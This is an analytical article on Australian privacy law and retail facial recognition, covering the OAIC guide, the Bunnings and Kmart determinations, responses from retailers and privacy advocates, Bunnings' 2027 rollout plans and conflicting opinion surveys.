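In the 2026 guide, the OAIC says an alternative to face scanning need not be "equally effective" or achieve "strictly like-for-like outcomes". A business must consider whether less intrusive methods could work practically and effectively towards the same outcome. This wording closely follows the Kmart determination, but the OAIC cites paragraph 161 of the Bunnings decision as its source. In that paragraph, the Tribunal found that less intrusive alternatives "could not achieve the same outcome" and that no other control could identify repeat offenders "in the way that FRT did".

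The two positions can be reconciled. A method that works less well than facial recognition can still count as an alternative, but it has to do the same job to a useful extent. In the Bunnings case, the experts thought nothing else would do the job consistently, so the Tribunal did not need to decide how effective an alternative would have to be. Its remark about alternatives is best read as a finding about Bunnings' stores, not as a rule that an alternative must work as well as facial recognition.

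But much depends on how the outcome is defined. Facial recognition will nearly always be the best option for "recognising banned people as they walk in", because that is what it does. If the outcome is "fewer attacks on staff", guards, training and court orders against repeat offenders are all real alternatives. The Tribunal used something close to the first definition for Bunnings, but in the Kmart case Kind warned against defining the action by the tool. The guide does not specify how broadly businesses should define the outcome, which is a significant gap.

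A hypothetical supermarket has one entrance and 15 banned customers. A guard with their photographs would recognise nine of them, and a camera system would recognise 14. Under the OAIC's test, the guard is a genuine alternative, and the supermarket would have to justify scanning thousands of shoppers a day to catch five more people. If the supermarket defined its outcome as catching nearly every banned customer, it could say that the guard fails. A shop could rule out almost any alternative this way, so the OAIC's test is more sensible.

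An ordinary shop would also struggle to match the facts of Bunnings' case. The Tribunal described the company's security environment as "significantly different from that of most other retailers". A typical supermarket sells knives, but customers cannot drive into it and it has fewer doors to watch. Its best argument would be a documented record of frequent violence by the same people. Squire Patton Boggs suggests that some other businesses could come closer, such as open-air markets that cover hectares, admit vehicles and have stallholders who work with potential weapons.

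Under the guide, occasional shoplifting fairly clearly doesn't justify face scanning. The OAIC says that scanning everyone is disproportionate for less serious activity without violence or "patterns of repeated misconduct". The guide is less clear about persistent theft without violence. This wording seems to allow scanning in such cases, but the case the OAIC describes as one where scanning may be proportionate involves significant levels of both theft and violence by repeat offenders. A supermarket that loses a lot of stock to the same few non-threatening thieves cannot tell from the guide whether it may scan its customers.

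## How did retailers and privacy advocates respond?

Most public reaction in November 2024 was to the Bunnings determination, which the OAIC released on the same day as the guide. Bunnings, CHOICE, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch and a national business group all put out statements that day, but none mentioned the guide. Early comment on the guide itself came from law firms and the trade press. The law firms disagreed about how much it helped with consent, and Biometric Update called it "blunt" about how facial recognition affects privacy. The clearest industry reaction to the guide came in July 2026, after the OAIC had revised it.

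### Staff safety

Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, said the company had used the technology to protect people from violence, and never for "convenience or saving money". Bunnings reported that abuse, threats and assaults in its stores had risen by 50% in a year. It also said one in five recorded thefts involved verbal or physical abuse of staff. According to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026), the company then released a montage of CCTV footage of attacks on its workers.

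Kind objected to scanning everyone else to deal with the violence, though she had not denied that the violence was real. The footage shows how bad the attacks were but not whether the attackers were already on a watchlist, so it is no answer to her objection. Bunnings conceded that its entrance poster had not mentioned facial recognition at first. It said it had changed the poster and its privacy policy during the trial, but the Tribunal later found the notices inadequate.

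In *Bunnings case shows the need for clarity on facial recognition technology* (2024), the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, an employers' group, said the determination added confusion for businesses that must also keep their workers safe under work health and safety law. Its chief executive, Andrew McKellar, said a "technicality" had undone a genuine effort to reduce risk.

McKellar had a point about the duties. In the OAIC's view, a general duty to keep staff safe does not itself authorise face scanning, and in 2024 few could have predicted how a tribunal would apply the exceptions to the consent requirement. The word "technicality" is harder to defend, because consent is the main protection the Act gives sensitive information.

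### Calls for a specific law

Digital Rights Watch's *OAIC Determination on Bunnings* (2024) praised the determination for "clearly setting the rules" for every business, whereas the employers saw confusion. The group still thought the law inadequate. Its digital rights advocate, Kate Bower, pointed out that the regulator had taken two and a half years to reach a decision. She wanted a better-resourced regulator, a right to take privacy complaints directly to court, and a law banning facial surveillance in shops.

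In CHOICE's *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* (2024), campaigner Rafi Alam welcomed the ruling and repeated the group's call for a "specific, fit-for-purpose law". He said use of the technology had grown while the case went on.

No guide could have met either demand. The Privacy Act is technology-neutral, so its rules apply to personal information however a business collects it. The OAIC can explain how it reads the exceptions to consent, but only parliament can remove them or ban a particular technology. A law specific to facial recognition might not suit the advocates either. South Australia's law for gambling venues makes the technology compulsory in some of them. The main argument against a complete ban is that it would also stop scanning in the stores with the strongest safety reasons for it.

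Retailers wanted clearer rules too, though for the opposite reason. Biometric Update's *Australian retailers show support for facial recognition in government consultation* describes a 2025 joint submission by the Australian Retailers Association and the National Retail Association, which were planning to merge as the Australian Retail Council. The associations said that uncertainty about consent and exemptions had held the technology back. In their view, the Act classed biometric data as sensitive without giving retailers a clear framework for collecting it. They asked for outcomes-based regulation and preferred guidance to strict mandates. The first guide had been out for months by then, so they presumably thought it left too much uncertain.

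The associations also wanted simpler compliance options and template documents for small retailers, which often buy ready-made systems and have no privacy lawyers. These would help with the paperwork, but a shopper's biometric template is just as sensitive in a small shop as in a large one. A retailer that cannot examine its vendor's software would also have difficulty noticing when it treats some customers unfairly.

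Bunnings supported the submission and sent in its own, which cited New Zealand, where the privacy commissioner had reviewed a trial by the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island and found it lawful and effective at reducing serious incidents. This is useful evidence that such a system can work, but much weaker evidence that one would be lawful in Australia. New Zealand law has no equivalent requirement for consent, as Campbell Featherston of the law firm Dentons New Zealand has explained.

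### From the Tribunal's decision to the revised guide

The February 2026 decision gave retailers much of what they had asked for. Two days later, The Nightly's *ARA warns on retail crime as Bunnings prepares for rollout* reported that Bunnings hoped to bring facial recognition back within 12 to 18 months.

Margarita Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, warned that the decision made consent "an optional constraint". She thought retailers would now need only a story about managing risk, supported by personal statements, and that the same reasoning could spread to workplaces and schools. She also noted that the OAIC's general guidelines illustrate the serious-threat exception with an outbreak of infectious disease, which is very different from the situation in a hardware shop.

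Her account makes the exception sound easier to use than it is. The Tribunal relied on expert evidence and incident records as well as what employees told it. But she was right that a shopper's wishes hardly matter once an exception applies.

Kind announced in a statement for the OAIC that she had not appealed. She said the decision confirmed a "high bar" and that retailers should treat it as a case study "rather than a green light". She accepted that the Act allows a balance between privacy and public safety, and promised to update the guidance for retailers who had been demanding more certainty.

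The industry also tried a new name for the technology, "suspect matching". In June, the Australian Retail Council's *WA trial strengthens case for responsible suspect matching technology* welcomed a police trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia and called for a national framework, to be developed with the OAIC, unions and others. The council's chief executive, Chris Rodwell, said that suspect matching was only about identifying a small group of dangerous repeat offenders. This fairly describes the watchlist but leaves out that the system measures every customer's face to find out who is not a suspect.

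When the revised guide appeared in July, the Shopping Centre Council of Australia welcomed it. Its chief executive, Angus Nardi, said in Inside Retail's *Retailers gain 'clarity' around facial recognition technology rules* that the guide would be "a useful reference point" for shopping centres. Kind instead emphasised caution, saying in the OAIC's announcement that Australian law required "a precautionary approach". Privacy advocates appear to have said little in public about the revision itself, but they objected later in the year, when retailers' plans became known.

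### The Coles and Woolworths tests

In August 2026 the *Australian Financial Review* revealed that Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains, had each tested facial recognition. Both companies disputed reports that the tests were trials in stores. Inside Retail's *Coles and Woolworths enter retail's facial recognition minefield* (2026) reports that Coles had run a "small, controlled proof of concept" without customer or staff data. Woolworths said it had tested the technology only at its New Zealand office, and would not say whether it was considering using it in Australian stores. If these accounts are accurate, neither company had yet scanned Australian shoppers, so neither had needed their consent or an exception.

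An OAIC spokeswoman nevertheless warned that the Bunnings decision "should not be read as a green light" for all retailers, according to *Australian privacy regulator warns retailers on facial recognition* (Vimal, 2026). She said the Tribunal had taken Bunnings' particular circumstances into account. The warning seems to have been needed, since Inside Retail's own article said the Tribunal had ruled that Bunnings did not break the law, although the Tribunal had upheld most of Kind's findings.

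ChannelNews' *Privacy Commissioner Back Trying To Nobble Retailers Protecting Shoppers & Staff* took the retailers' side and argued that the regulator's stance could let criminals escape. The article says that incidents in Victoria rose by more than 20% in 2025, but the official figures it cites show a rise of only 1.1% in crimes recorded at retail locations. Assaults in shops rose by 5.1%. Inside Retail adds that about a third of workers in a survey by the shop workers' union did not feel safe at work. The assault and survey figures are good reasons to protect staff better, but they don't show that face scanning would do it better than more guards.

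Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) describes critics' fears that supermarkets could go beyond security by combining face data with loyalty cards and payment records, and eventually use digital price labels to charge people different prices. Coles denied that it would use facial recognition for marketing or pricing, or to monitor ordinary customers. The permitted general situations would do little to justify such uses, because personalised pricing neither prevents a serious threat nor deals with a crime, so a retailer would need consent. The more realistic danger is probably that a shop installs the cameras to detect violent offenders, then gradually widens the watchlist to people whose conduct was less serious.

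The dispute also revived interest in legislation. Vimal reports that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, indicated she might consider new rules on facial recognition before a wider overhaul of privacy law. Her opposition counterpart, Michaelia Cash, urged the government to make the law clearer. Neither committed to the ban that Digital Rights Watch wanted.

### Bunnings' national rollout

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores. The rollout will start in South Australia in February 2027 and continue in Victoria from the middle of the year, with the other states and territories following later in 2027. Bunnings (2026) had announced in July that the system was already running in all its New Zealand shops, and reported that 69% of its team members there said it had improved safety.

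Bunnings says on its web page about the plans that it is applying the Tribunal's findings and the OAIC's guidance. It says it is also completing a privacy impact assessment, which it did not do before the first trial. It promises to use the system only against "serious harm", which covers violence, threats and weapons, but also verbal assault, high-value theft and organised retail crime. People will stay on the watchlist for 24 months if they do not offend again.

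If a face matches nobody on the list, the new system will delete the image and template within two seconds. Deletion took an average of 4.17 milliseconds in the first trial, although an average and a maximum are not directly comparable. Two seconds is probably quick enough for the OAIC, which tells shops to delete unmatched faces immediately. But the Tribunal counted deletion within milliseconds in Bunnings' favour, and it has not examined the new system.

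Bunnings had said it was engaging with the OAIC about its plans, but an OAIC spokesperson told Information Age that the regulator had played no role in "endorsing or approving" them.

The company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. It has a little over 300 stores, so each averaged roughly one event every two weeks. The Tribunal had seen records of threatening or abusive behaviour in a store at least every two to three days, so either the trial stores were worse than average or the two counts use different definitions. Some stores also have fewer events than the average and may need their own risk assessments.

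Bunnings also said that repeat offenders accounted for 28% of violent or aggressive incidents between July 2021 and June 2026, according to an AAP report published by the Kyabram Free Press. In 2024 it had said that the same group caused about 70% of incidents. The older figure may include theft, which would explain much of the gap. Even so, 28% is much weaker evidence for a company whose main argument is violence. That share of last year's total is about 2,260 incidents, and the cameras could not prevent all of them.

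Rita Matulionyte, a technology law expert at Macquarie University, concluded that the system would not affect the "vast majority of incidents". Her arithmetic is right, but it may not decide the legal question, because the Tribunal accepted that Bunnings could target only repeat offenders. Lauren Perry, a specialist in responsible technology at the University of Technology Sydney, argued that the system was disproportionate because millions of people would have to give up biometric data to "buy nails" on account of a handful of people on a watchlist.

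Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch told Information Age that no use of facial recognition in public places was responsible, and that employers could use the cameras to monitor staff, for instance to time toilet breaks. John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, another digital rights group, said that cameras help to investigate crime but do not prevent it, and that Bunnings already had cameras. Ordinary CCTV, however, cannot alert staff when a banned person walks in. Pane's stronger objection is that the system treats every customer as a possible criminal until it has checked their face.

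### What the opinion surveys asked

Both sides say the public agrees with them. Kind cited the OAIC's own survey, in which the share of people who named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. Retailers cite polling by the research company RedBridge, which the Australian Retail Council's *Australians overwhelmingly back facial recognition to protect retail workers from serious crime* presents as evidence of overwhelming support. Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* describes an independent academic survey.

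| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOICE | National sample, January 2023 | Whether businesses must tell customers before they enter | 83% agreed |
| Monash University | 2,006 adults, April–May 2024 | Whether people want to know about the technology and have a chance to consent | 90% did |
| Monash University | As above | Using it to track and target shoppers | 15% in favour |
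| Australian Retail Council | 2,021 voters, October 2025 | Using it to identify people who have assaulted staff or customers | 80% in favour |
| OAIC | 1,504 adults, March 2026 | The biggest privacy risks people face today | 45% included facial recognition |

These results are compatible because the OAIC asked what worries people, while the retailers asked about one purpose that few would oppose. Someone can think facial recognition is dangerous in general and still want a shop to recognise a man who has hit a cashier. If both percentages held for the same population, at least 25% of people would hold both views, since 45% and 80% add up to 125%.

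Each side's figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. OAIC's *Introduction to privacy* shows that concern about every risk on the list rose between 2023 and 2026. Concern about AI systems using personal information rose by 26 percentage points and concern about companies sending data overseas by 20, compared with 18 for facial recognition, so much of the increase for facial recognition may come from a general rise in anxiety about privacy. The retailers' questions, as the council reports them, describe the offender the system is looking for and leave out everyone else it scans. A poll that Bunnings cited in New Zealand found 93% support for the technology "if it improved safety by more than 10 per cent", wording that assumes the benefit.

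The hardest result for retailers to satisfy is that 90% of people want notice and a chance to consent. A shop can give notice, but it cannot let people refuse a scan and still come in, because banned customers would refuse too. None of the reported questions covered the choice Bunnings' customers will have from February, which is whether to accept a scan of their own face on every visit so that the shop can recognise a few violent offenders.
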